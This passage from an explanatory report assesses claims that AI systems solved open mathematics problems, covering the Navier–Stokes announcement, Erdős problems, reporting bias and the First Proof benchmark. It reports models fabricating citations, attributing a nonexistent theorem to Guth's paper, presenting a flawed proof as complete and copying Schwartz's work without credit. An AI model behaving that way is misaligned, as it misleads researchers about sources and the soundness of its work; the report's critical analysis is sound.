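All three limits (hard-to-read prose, a debatable statement and a mismatch between paper and code) came up in the most famous case so far, which concerned the Navier–Stokes equations. These equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treated as a continuous substance. Mathematicians wanted to know whether an incompressible fluid in three dimensions that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official statement offers four routes to the prize. Routes A and B require a proof that the motion always stays smooth, while C and D require an example in which it breaks down and allow an outside force to push the fluid.

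On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of C and D, with a 166-page manuscript and a Lean version. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms, spirals inward and becomes longer and thinner, and its speed grows without bound while its energy stays finite.

According to OpenAI, the work began on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. They gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents. After nearly 100 agents settled a related question about frictionless fluids in about 50 hours, the researchers moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that result. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. The group of about 10,000 agents that found the proof finished about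 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model than the one behind those agents, then took another 17 hours to produce the Lean version. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) put the computing cost of the Navier–Stokes solution at $6 million to $10 million, based on OpenAI's prices for its best public model.

Several people were already close to a solution. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the method to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. They combined infinitely many well-behaved solutions, which they call layers, into a cascade that blows up. By 2023 this worked for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. But the force they needed was too irregular to meet Clay's conditions, and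 the remaining task was to make it smooth.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge, working with several AI models, overcame that obstacle for the Euler equations and released their result about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. They also had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about how much the company knew of this work, which affects credit but not whether the result is correct. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI's researchers or agents knew more than the company has admitted, since he and Alpöge had used its products. OpenAI denies having seen any of the work before it was released. At first the company said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has since cited an internal investigation, which the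 company says confirmed that Buckmaster's Codex prompts could not have influenced the system.

Experts found the manuscript almost unreadable. Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians who tested AlphaEvolve, complained to NPR that it didn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones. He nevertheless described a consensus that the result was correct. Mathematicians had accepted the theorem before they could follow the paper, largely because the Lean code compiled as expected.

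### Where the paper and the code differ

Bastounis and colleagues published their comparison of the two on 6 October. It gives two detailed examples of a mismatch. One concerns Lemma 8.6 of the paper, which deals with undoing a derivative. N⁻¹F is the function whose derivative in a certain fixed direction is F. The lemma limits how large N⁻¹F and its derivatives can be:

Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

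Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖G‖ᵣ is the largest size that G or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches, and C and K are constants that do not depend on F. The Lean version is weaker because it requires control over one more derivative of F. Both proofs split F into waves and add up their contributions, but the Lean proof uses a series that shrinks faster than the one in the paper, which requires the extra derivative.

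The other mismatch is in a step towards showing that two solutions of the equations must be the same. The paper bounds a term involving pressure using the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean version uses both that size and how steeply the difference varies from place to place, and it avoids a theorem that the paper cites from earlier work.

Neither example shows that the written proof is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues explicitly do not claim that it is. The extra derivative in Lemma 8.6 looks harmless, since smooth functions have derivatives of every order and the argument probably still works if it uses one more. But a mathematician who wants to use the lemma exactly as printed cannot cite the Lean code as support. Even if the code is sound, the paper needs the same review as any other.

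Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, the Cambridge mathematician who led the study, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. That is plausible, because a different model wrote the Lean version, and any valid argument would have passed the check. In giving this reply, OpenAI also concedes Hansen's main point, because if there are two proofs, Lean has checked only the one that is not in the paper.

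### How far mathematicians accept the result

Specialists in fluids objected to the statement. Most of them had been looking for a blowup caused by the fluid's own motion, without any outside force. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that three mathematicians posted a proof on 18 September that OpenAI's method can never be extended to that case. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago concluded that the Clay problem is settled but the main problem is not. The official problem, which Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote in 2000, differs from the question that most experts cared about. No formal check could have revealed this, since the Lean statement agrees with the official one. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled the problem was solved.

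Official bodies have been more cautious than the specialists. On 10 September, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the announcement a milestone but said only that the problem "may finally have been resolved". A day later, the Clay institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised a "deliberately unhurried" review. Its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted. Even if a journal had printed the proof on the day of the announcement, Clay could not have considered it for the prize before September 2028. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the money.

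By late November 2026, there was broad agreement that the theorem is true as Clay stated it, but the written proof had not been checked separately. The version without an outside force remained unsettled. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a blowup in that case too, but they did not release a numerical data file that others need to check a key step.

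## Establishing whether the result is new and how hard people had tried

A proof can pass every check in Lean even if someone published the same theorem fifty years ago. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, therefore assess originality separately, through a search of earlier work and expert judgment. A new result may still have been easy to obtain, because a problem can stay open just because few people have worked on it.

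The best evidence on both points comes from the thousands of problems that Paul Erdős posed in papers and letters before his death in 1996. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, they range from minor curiosities to central open problems. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how hobbyists and AI companies came to use the site as an informal test of their models.

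### What "open" means on a list

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025). GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers that Bloom had not known about. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces the error to a change of wording. The mathematician Mark Sellke had written that the ten problems were "listed as open", but Weil called them unsolved in a post he later deleted.

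Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney explain the difference in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). In practice, "open" on Bloom's site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. The label is weak evidence that a problem is unsolved and no evidence that anyone has tried to solve it. At the end of October 2025, 685 of the 1,105 problems were labelled open.

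A solution can get lost because it uses different terms or doesn't mention Erdős. Problem #1089, from 1975, concerns the number of different distances between points in high-dimensional space. Two mathematicians answered it in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked. An answer can even come before the question. Marshall Hall gave a counterexample to #707 decades before Erdős posed it.

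Other lists have the same weakness. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, dropped a question in group theory after a review found the answer in the literature. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted papers, presents its results as evidence about the kinds of claims people make, not as a definitive count of open problems solved.

### From a known proof to a new combination

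Novelty comes in degrees. A literature search can place a result on a range like this one:

| Relation to earlier work | What the search finds | Erdős problem |
|---|---|---|
| Known result, known proof | A published solution that uses the same argument | #333 |
| Known result, new proof | A published solution that uses a different argument | #281 |
| Adaptation | No solution, but a theorem or proof that needs only modest changes | #652, #728 |
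| New combination | The separate techniques, but no close model for the whole proof | #1051 |

To check whether a theorem is new, a reviewer first searches for the statement itself, including under other names and as a special case of more general theorems. If the search finds nothing, the reviewer finds the closest earlier proofs and compares them with the model's proof step by step. Specialists are much better at this than outsiders because they know which results are folklore and which papers to check.

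Erdős problem #333 shows how quickly a literature search can overturn a claim of novelty. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. He believed it was the first time a language model had solved an Erdős problem entirely on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the problem in a 1977 paper.

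Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that an AI solution to #281 was announced as new before an earlier solution with a different proof turned up. A second proof can be valuable, since its method may work elsewhere, but it cannot support the claim that a model solved what no person had. Feng and colleagues still list #281 in their table of new results by AI, so readers of such tables need to know whether "new" refers to the theorem or to the proof.

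Barreto and his friend Liam Price had better luck with #728, which GPT-5.2 Pro solved in early January 2026. Aristotle, an AI system from the start-up Harmonic, produced a Lean proof. The problem concerns factorials, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. It asks how large the gap a + b − n can be when a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)! without remainder. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, translated the Lean proof into ordinary mathematics. It shows that gaps of about any chosen multiple of log n occur infinitely often, even if a and b both have to stay well away from 0 and n. The argument has three main steps:

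1. **Simplify.** Set n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that the gap is k. Write C(x, y) for the number of ways to choose y things from x. The condition then becomes that C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m).
2. **Take one prime at a time.** The division works if every prime p divides C(2m, m) at least as many times as it divides C(m + k, k). By a theorem of Ernst Kummer, the number of times p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. For instance, 5 is 101 in binary, and adding it to itself takes two carries. Sure enough, C(10, 5) = 252 is divisible by 2 exactly twice.
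3. **Find a good m.** Primes above 2k never cause trouble. For the rest, a counting argument shows that some m between any large M and 2M produces plenty of carries for all of them at once, while none of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of any of them.

No one has found an earlier solution, but the search found closely related results. Carl Pomerance had already used Kummer's theorem, and the idea that the digits of a number behave almost randomly, to show that n + k divides C(2n, n) for almost all n when k is fixed. The AI proof lets k grow with log n and handles a more complicated divisor. Barreto stresses how closely it follows earlier human arguments. Sothanaphan describes #728 as the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved by an AI system on its own, while *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls it open but minor and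 says it was solved with known methods. These descriptions are compatible, since an AI system could have solved the problem on its own by adapting earlier work.

Problem #1051 is further along the range. The task is to determine whether the sum 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + … must be irrational if the whole numbers a₁, a₂, … grow at least as fast as c^(2^n) for some c above 1. Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini model, proved that it must. Related papers existed, but none settled the question. The proof uses the classical idea of discarding the first terms and studying the rest, but Feng and colleagues found no human argument that had directly inspired it. They call the problem "slightly non-trivial" and of mild interest. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture is further along still, because it used tools from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody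 had successfully applied to that problem.

### Whether the model had seen the answer

When a search turns up an earlier proof, the model may have copied it or rediscovered it independently. The earlier authors get credit for the theorem either way, but only an independent rediscovery is evidence that the model can prove theorems of that difficulty.

Aletheia produced four solutions that its developers class as independent rediscoveries, but the evidence for independence varies a lot. The evidence is strongest for part of #935, which concerns consecutive numbers with many repeated prime factors. In November 2025, Wouter van Doorn had posted the same construction on Bloom's site, on the page of a different problem. Feng and colleagues checked Aletheia's reasoning log and confirmed that the model had not opened that page, and the comment was too recent to be in its training data. The model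 could still have learned the standard ingredients from older work, and Feng and colleagues consider the argument an exercise for a graduate student.

The evidence is much weaker for #1089. Aletheia never opened the 1981 paper that contains the answer, but that paper's sequel appears many times in its log. Feng and colleagues consider this a very likely case of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without attribution. A log of what a model looked up during a run doesn't show what it learned in training.

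Contamination can come from unlikely places. Write c(m) for the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. Problem #397 asks whether products of different values of c are equal in only finitely many cases. Aletheia found an infinite family of such cases, which begins with

c(3) · c(4) · c(50) = c(2) · c(6) · c(49).

GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle later found the same family. The problem then turned out to be essentially a question from the 2012 test that selected China's olympiad team. People had discussed it on a public forum, where one complained that it was "too easy". A search limited to research journals would have missed the question. Both models may have seen it in training, in which case their agreement is little evidence of either model's ability.

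### Why 13 of 700 is not a rate of proving open problems

Most of these cases come from one week in December 2025, when Google DeepMind gave Aletheia all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia's built-in checker reviewed its solutions in ordinary mathematical language, and people graded only those that passed.

| Stage | Problems |
|---|---|
| Listed as open | 700 |
| Answer passed Aletheia's own checker | 212 |
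| People reached a definite verdict | 200 |
| Answer correct under some reading of the problem | 63 |
| Answer correct for the intended problem | 13 |
| No earlier solution found | 4 |
| No earlier solution found, and whole problem solved | 2 |

Aletheia completely solved #652 and #1051, though the solution to #652 follows immediately from a published theorem. For each of the other two apparently new results, Aletheia answered one part of a problem. The remaining nine of the 13 are the four rediscoveries and five problems, including #333, for which Aletheia found a solution already in print.

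Nine of Aletheia's 13 successes were on problems that were not open, so 13 out of 700, or about 2 percent, is not the rate at which it can solve open problems. Finding a proof in the literature is a different task from inventing one and should not count toward that rate.

The 700 is also wrong, because it counts entries on a website, some of which already had solutions that nobody had noticed, while others misstated what Erdős meant. Fifty of Aletheia's answers were technically correct but solved a problem he had not intended, often a trivial one. Removing the nine known cases from both the 13 and the 700 gives 4 of 691, or 0.6 percent, but an unknown number of solved and misstated problems remain among the 691. There may also be correct proofs among the 488 answers that the checker rejected and nobody read. The fraction 13/700 is the share of entries that Aletheia helped to settle or correct,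 which is useful to the editor of the list.

The count of new results was once as high as nine. It was down to five when Feng and colleagues posted their paper, with eight results already in the literature, and it fell to four when van Doorn pointed out his comment. Every reduction came from the discovery of earlier work, not from a mathematical error. Settling novelty and the intended meaning took the team longer than checking the proofs. They call their classification an upper bound on novelty, which is the right way to read any claim that a result is new, because no search can rule out an earlier paper with the same result.

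### Questions from Banach-space theory

Erdős problems are an unusual sample, since one man posed them and many are short puzzles about whole numbers. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) worked instead on Banach spaces, which are vector spaces, often with infinitely many dimensions, in which each vector has a length. Their automated system uses ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and OpenAI's Codex agents to find questions left open in research papers and try to answer them, and people check the results.

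Acuaviva and Acuaviva distinguish several outcomes of such a search. The system may find a proof or a counterexample, it may find that the answer is already implicit in known results, or it may find an obstruction that explains why the question is still open. Recording full solutions separately from questions that the literature had already answered avoids the confusion in Weil's post. Like Erdős's lesser problems, most of the questions were ones their authors had mentioned but not pursued, and Acuaviva and Acuaviva say that these are often not the central problems of a field.

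They therefore also gave the model five problems that specialists had chosen as serious research targets. One builds on a classical theorem that every space with infinitely many dimensions contains infinitely many vectors of length 1 that are all at least 1 + ε apart from one another, for some fixed ε above zero. The problem is whether this still holds over the complex numbers if two vectors count as the same whenever one is the other multiplied by a complex number of size 1.

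Mathematicians had come close. They could already get distances greater than 1 in every such space, but they could get a fixed margin only in spaces with additional geometric properties. The model's proof gives a fixed margin in every such space. Acuaviva and Acuaviva checked it by reading it, without a formal proof. If it is correct, it fills a gap that people had clearly identified and worked on.

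### Hard or merely neglected

Partial results like these are the best sign of human effort, because they show that capable people worked on a problem and where they got stuck. Papers devoted to the problem are also good evidence, especially if they describe methods that failed. Other researchers may never have noticed a question that appears only once, at the end of a paper on something else.

Prizes are harder to interpret. Erdős offered $10 or $25 for some problems and thousands for those he considered important or difficult. The amount reflects his informed but fallible opinion at the time, and he couldn't know how many people would later try the problem. A problem's age is a worse guide. Bloom's site still listed #1089 as open fifty years after Erdős posed it, though a remark had been enough to answer it.

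Some evidence suggests that many of the problems were neglected. From January 2024 to August 2025, before AI models had much effect, 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved. Some of these changes only recorded that someone had rediscovered or verified an older proof, and the rest may have needed little more than the attention Bloom's list brought them. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems Aletheia resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. They add that it is very unusual for mathematicians' own results to duplicate the literature so often. They suspect that many AI solutions are so simple that nobody would have noticed them if a person had found them, and that people may have found even the apparently new ones years ago without bothering to publish.

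When Bloom started the site, he hoped modern methods might clear away the obscure problems and leave a core of difficult ones that would "demonstrate the limits of our knowledge". As that happens, the label "open" becomes more informative, because a problem still unsolved after repeated sweeps by companies and hobbyists is more likely to be hard than one that was on the list in 2023.

Fame is also an imperfect guide to difficulty, because people can work hard in the wrong direction. Most mathematicians believed the unit distance conjecture was true, so they had less reason to look for the counterexample that disproved it.

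### From "nobody had" to "nobody could"

When people have tried and failed to solve a problem, the strength of that evidence about human capability depends on how many serious attempts they made. The arithmetic of pass@k applies to people too. If each serious attempt by a competent mathematician has an independent 20 percent chance of success, two attempts will both fail 64 percent of the time, so two failures are very weak evidence that the problem is harder than that. Twenty attempts would all fail only about 1 percent of the time, so twenty failures would be good evidence that the chance of success per attempt is below 20 percent.

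After twenty failed tries at a problem, the chance of success on each try could still be 2 percent. At that rate, twenty failures in a row are more likely than not, yet a hundred tries would have an 87 percent chance of producing at least one success. This calculation assumes that the tries are independent, but mathematicians in the same field learn the same methods and get stuck in the same places. For most Erdős problems, nobody knows how many tries there were, because people rarely publish their failures.

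The evidence on the Erdős problems mostly suggests that mathematicians could have solved them without AI. Van Doorn had the construction for #935 before Aletheia did. Pomerance extended his earlier work to reach similar results to #728 after its proof was out, but this is weaker evidence, because proving something is much easier once you know that it is true and roughly how the proof goes. Feng and colleagues judge that the right expert could easily have answered any of the open questions Aletheia settled, with the possible exception of #1051.

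A stronger claim would need a record of several specialists working on the problem for a long time, with today's methods and computers, and failing at an obstacle they could describe. The model's proof would have to get past that obstacle with an idea missing from their papers. Better still, someone could keep the proof secret and pay a new group of specialists, given only the problem statement, to work on it for a year. No such trial accompanied Aletheia's results or the proof of #728. Failure would show only that these specialists could not solve the problem in a year, but unlike "no person had solved it", that is a definite claim about human ability.

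A good reply to these objections is that although the right expert could perhaps have solved each problem, no one person is the right expert for all of them. Aletheia went through 700 problems in a week, and the answers it found were scattered across decades of papers in several fields. A model that could reliably find overlooked solutions wherever they lay would be doing something no individual can, even if every solution was easy. On this view, contamination is hardly an objection, because having read nearly everything is the advantage the model is supposed to have.

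The word "reliably" is the difficulty, because 137 of the 200 answers with a definite verdict were fundamentally flawed, and a team of mathematicians had to find the 13 good ones. Feng and colleagues point out that claims about AI speeding up science usually leave out the time people spend checking wrong answers and searching the literature for earlier work. An individual is also the wrong comparison for a claim about breadth. The visitors to Bloom's site, who together know a great deal of mathematics, had been finding forgotten solutions for years. A fair test would give such a group the same 700 problems and as many hours as the mathematicians spent sorting Aletheia's answers, then compare what the group and Aletheia found.

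## Counting the failures behind the announced successes

Readers can calculate Aletheia's success rate because its developers reported on all 700 problems they gave it. Most announcements name only the problem that a model solved, so readers can't tell whether the model usually succeeds or almost never does.

### How rare successes become news

Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a certain problem, and 500 people each try it once, independently. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

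1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99 percent.

On average, five people will get a solution and 495 won't. The pass@k formula applies here too, although nobody picked the best of 500 answers. Each of the five can truthfully say they made a single attempt, without knowing about the other 495.

The same thing happens when one person tries many problems. If a model has a 1.5 percent chance of solving each of 650 problems, one attempt at each should produce about ten solutions and 640 failures. Ten solutions posted over a month would look like steady progress through the list, even though the model had failed on more than 98 percent of the problems.

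*Reporting bias* is the distortion that results when people publish successes more readily than failures. Tao (2026) gave two reasons for it in a January post about AI and open problems. People have little incentive to report that their model made no real progress, and negative results are less likely to spread on social media than positive ones.

Reporting bias makes an announced proof weaker evidence about the model, though the proof is no less valid. Suppose one model solves a problem half the time and another solves it 1 percent of the time. If a developer promises in advance to make one attempt and report the outcome, a success is 50 times as likely with the better model, so it is strong evidence that the model is good. If 500 people try and only the successes become public, news of a solution is almost certain with either model, so it barely helps to tell them apart.

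Research papers have the same bias. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* found 717 records of named open problems in papers posted between March and August 2026 whose authors disclosed a substantive use of AI. By those authors' own accounts, 510 of the problems, or 71 percent, were fully solved and only 103 were still open. But 71 percent is not a success rate, because mathematicians seldom write papers about problems on which they made no progress.

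### Four shortcomings of the evidence

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) restates the claim that AI can do mathematics to say that some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks with some success rate. People who disagree about AI's abilities may simply have different specifics in mind for each "some". A typical announcement specifies the task but omits most of the other details.

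Tao complains that most of the evidence does not come from controlled experiments. Adamczewski and Bloom arrange his objections into four shortcomings:

1. Reporting bias: people announce successes and not failures, so nobody knows the success rate.
2. Undisclosed costs: announcements often omit the number of attempts and the amount of computing, so nobody knows what a success costs.
3. Unclear human guidance: skilled users may have steered the model towards the answer, and outsiders can't judge how much without seeing the prompts.
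4. Contamination: it is often unclear how much of the solution was already in the literature.

They describe announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator". They add a fifth shortcoming, which is that nobody systematically tries different models on the same problems, so outsiders can't tell which model is best or when models first became able to prove such results.

The four shortcomings Tao identifies all make a model look better than it is, so their errors add up instead of cancelling out. Hidden failures and hidden attempts make the denominator of the success rate too small, while human help and contamination inflate the numerator with successes that are partly other people's work. Tao also says that the AI industry's financial incentives reward achievements that are easy to demonstrate and quote.

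### A public log of attempts

One remedy is to record every attempt, whatever its outcome. The mathematician Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven set up a website for this, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*. It collects models' attempts at open problems from Bloom's list and from MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for professional mathematicians. Anyone may contribute an attempt if it comes from one of the most advanced models. Most of the attempts are by GPT-5.2 Pro.

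On this site, "solved" means only that the model claimed to have a solution. Reviewers can then label the attempt as incorrect, partial, plausible or accepted. Other labels cover answers that reproduce a known result, follow trivially from one, or satisfy the wording of a problem without addressing what its author meant. Aletheia's developers took a long time to make much the same distinctions.

In his January post, Tao put the true success rate on Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two", citing the site. With more than 600 problems open, he wrote, even this rate produced an impressively large number of contributions. But the successes were overwhelmingly among the easier problems, and he saw no sign that the typical Erdős problem was within reach.

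The figure is approximate. Tao did not give the counts behind it, and the site's introduction has no totals. Volunteers decide which attempts to submit, so some reporting bias probably remains. The rate also mostly describes GPT-5.2 Pro, so it is a poor guide to the models OpenAI has released since.

Successes need as much checking as failures. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported the low success rate alongside the model's solution to problem #281. Tao called the solution "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI system solving an open problem, but an earlier solution later turned up.

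According to The Decoder, Tao also estimated that one to two percent of the open Erdős problems were simple enough for AI tools to solve with minimal human help. This is a share of problems, not of attempts. The two are easy to confuse, and the difference matters when deciding whether to try again. If each of 650 problems had a 1.5 percent chance of being solved on each attempt, ten attempts at each would solve about 91 of them. If the model could always solve the same ten easy problems and never any of the others, ten attempts at each would still solve only ten. Successes cluster among the easier problems, which suggests that the truth is closer to the second case.

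### First Proof's second batch

The organisers of First Proof went further in their second batch and ran every test themselves. In the first batch, in February 2026, participants had run their own systems, and OpenAI acknowledged that people had picked some of its answers as the best of a few attempts. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers prevented this kind of selection.

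The organisers collected ten problems that had come up in mathematicians' research. Each contributor had a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online, so every problem was solvable and no model could have read the solution. They first let contributors try their problems on several public models for up to 30 minutes, and dropped two candidates whose answers followed quickly from published results. The models solved none of the remaining ten.

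Four systems took part. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received the same short prompt for every problem. The other three were scaffolds built by university teams. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the UCLA Moonshot Harness both relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, while Princeton's Momus used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers turned down offers to test companies' internal models. The results therefore reflect what the public could use at the time, which may have been weaker than what the companies had.

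Thirty specialists graded the answers without knowing which system had written each one, and every answer had two or three referees. An answer passed if the editors judged it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. An error in a proof counted as minor if the referees would trust a specialist to fix it without checking the correction.

ProofCouncil returned nothing for one problem because of faults in OpenAI's service, which left 39 answers. Seventeen of them passed.

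| System | Passing answers | Total cost | Cost per passing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 of 9 | $3,186 | $531 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 of 10 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus | 1 of 10 | $1,014 | $1,014 |
| At least one of the four | 7 of 10 problems | $9,116 | $1,302 per problem |

The Momus team reported that timeouts or similar faults corrupted at least four of its calls to the model, so the score may be too low. The cost is an estimate based on the number of tokens used.

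### Why "seven of ten" is nobody's score

Tao accurately summarises the outcome as seven of ten problems with at least one passing answer. That total combines the results of four systems, none of which solved seven problems on its own. Only ProofCouncil passed on the problems in discrete probability and stochastic equations.

Getting all seven proofs meant paying for four systems and then finding the 17 good answers among the 39, which was not easy. For example, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to the problem on stochastic equations was presented as a complete proof but misapplied a published result at the crucial point. According to the organisers' report, a non-expert would have had trouble locating the error.

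If the four systems had succeeded independently at the rates in the table, they would have solved about nine problems between them. They solved only seven because they tended to succeed and fail on the same problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA system solved exactly the same five, although the UCLA system cost 41 times as much. Similarly, if the 500 people in the calculation all use the same model, their attempts share its weaknesses, and the chance that at least one succeeds can be well below 99 percent.

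Even the best single score is open to interpretation. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives it as six or seven out of ten. ProofCouncil passed six problems and returned nothing for another, which Abouzaid and colleagues find it plausible that it would have solved, since it did at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on all the others. Seven out of ten would therefore count a solution that ProofCouncil never produced. The score is six out of ten as a measure of how dependable the system is in use, because a missing answer is then a failure. If the aim is to measure its mathematical ability, that problem should be left out because it was not properly attempted, and the score is six out of nine.

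Nature called the test the first to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. It also reported that the systems had not matched the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians, but the test could not establish this because no mathematician attempted all ten problems. The human score of ten out of ten combines the work of ten different contributors or teams, and each problem was included only because its contributors had already solved it.

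### What the failures revealed

Because the organisers published everything, readers can see where the systems failed as well as how often. Two systems gave essentially flawless proofs for a problem in lattice theory on which its contributors had spent four to five months. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry that Larry Guth of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated had taken him about two weeks, at a third of his working time. The time that people need is evidently a poor guide to what a model can solve, and a list of successes alone would not have shown this.

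The referees complained repeatedly that the answers covered routine steps in great detail and hurried over the hardest ones, sometimes with a claim that a key point followed from "standard arguments". They also found citations to papers that did not contain the cited results. For Guth's problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove and attributed it to one of Guth's own papers, which contains no such theorem.

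Other answers took ideas from papers without credit. Richard Schwartz of Brown University contributed a problem related to his published work on paper Möbius bands. ProofCouncil's answer followed his paper line by line in places, down to the labels, and never cited it. A journal would probably have rejected the answer at once, but it passed because the rules graded any comprehensible and correct proof as minor revisions or better, however bad its citations. The 17 passes therefore count correct proofs, whether or not they were publishable.

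In October, First Proof (2026) published the results of a third batch of problems. ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra, answered nine of ten correctly for $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra alone answered seven for $36. A system built on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, made major errors in every answer. Each problem was solved by at least one system, so the combined score was again higher than any single system's. First Proof describes ProofCouncil's nine as two more than in the previous batch, which implies seven, but the June report gives it six passes. The discrepancy may come from the problem for which ProofCouncil returned nothing.

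The organisers also changed the grading. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), referees now score correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a missing citation is visible even when the proof is correct. Wrong answers can earn negative scores, which gives developers a reason to build systems that return nothing when they have no proof. This could save mathematicians time, since a fluent but wrong proof may take days to check.

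First Proof largely overcomes the four shortcomings Tao identified, but only on a small scale. Ten problems are too few to show that a system that passes six is better than one that passes five, and each batch needs thirty experts. Adamczewski and Bloom add that problems with short known proofs may not be hard enough for current systems, which is one reason their benchmark uses a fixed list of open problems.

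### What a report has to disclose

Most claims still come from developers and users who ran the tests themselves. Readers can calculate a success rate from such a report only if it gives:

- the problems tried, including the unsolved ones;
- how the developer chose them;
- the number of attempts at each;
- the budget for each attempt;
- the stopping rule, which is how the developer decided when to stop trying.

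A list of the problems tried lets readers calculate a success rate. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports 372 results from about 4,000 problems for OpenAI's October release. Readers also need to know what counts as a problem. Adamczewski and Bloom mention a proof-search agent that resolved nine of 353 statements of Erdős problems, or 2.5 percent, but some statements were parts or variants of the same problem. The nine belonged to seven problems, and the agent unambiguously resolved four of those.

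The choice of problems can raise or lower a reported success rate. The same agent worked on every Erdős statement that volunteers had written in Lean, regardless of mathematical interest. First Proof's preliminary tests removed problems with easily found answers, which made the batch harder. A developer could make a batch easier by running a cheap model on thousands of problems, keeping the few hundred that looked promising, and reporting the success rate on those.

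The number of attempts matters because the share of problems solved can be far higher than the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose a company tries 100 problems 20 times each and solves 30 of the problems at least once. It can report a 30 percent success rate, but if all the problems were equally hard, a 1.8 percent chance of success per attempt would be enough to produce that result.

The cost of a proof should include the money spent on failed attempts. ProofCouncil spent $1,240 on the six problems it solved in June, or about $207 each. It spent another $1,945 on three problems it failed to solve, including $951 on Guth's. With those failures included, each proof cost about $531, which a reader who saw only the successes would underestimate.

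A stopping rule can distort the rate even if the developer reports every attempt. Suppose each attempt has a chance p of success, and the developer stops at the first success and reports one success in however many attempts it took. Sometimes success comes early by luck, and the reported rate is then far too high. Averaged over many such experiments, it is

−p · ln p / (1 − p).

If p is 1 percent, the average reported rate is about 4.7 percent, nearly five times the true rate. A developer can avoid this by fixing the number of attempts in advance and completing all of them.

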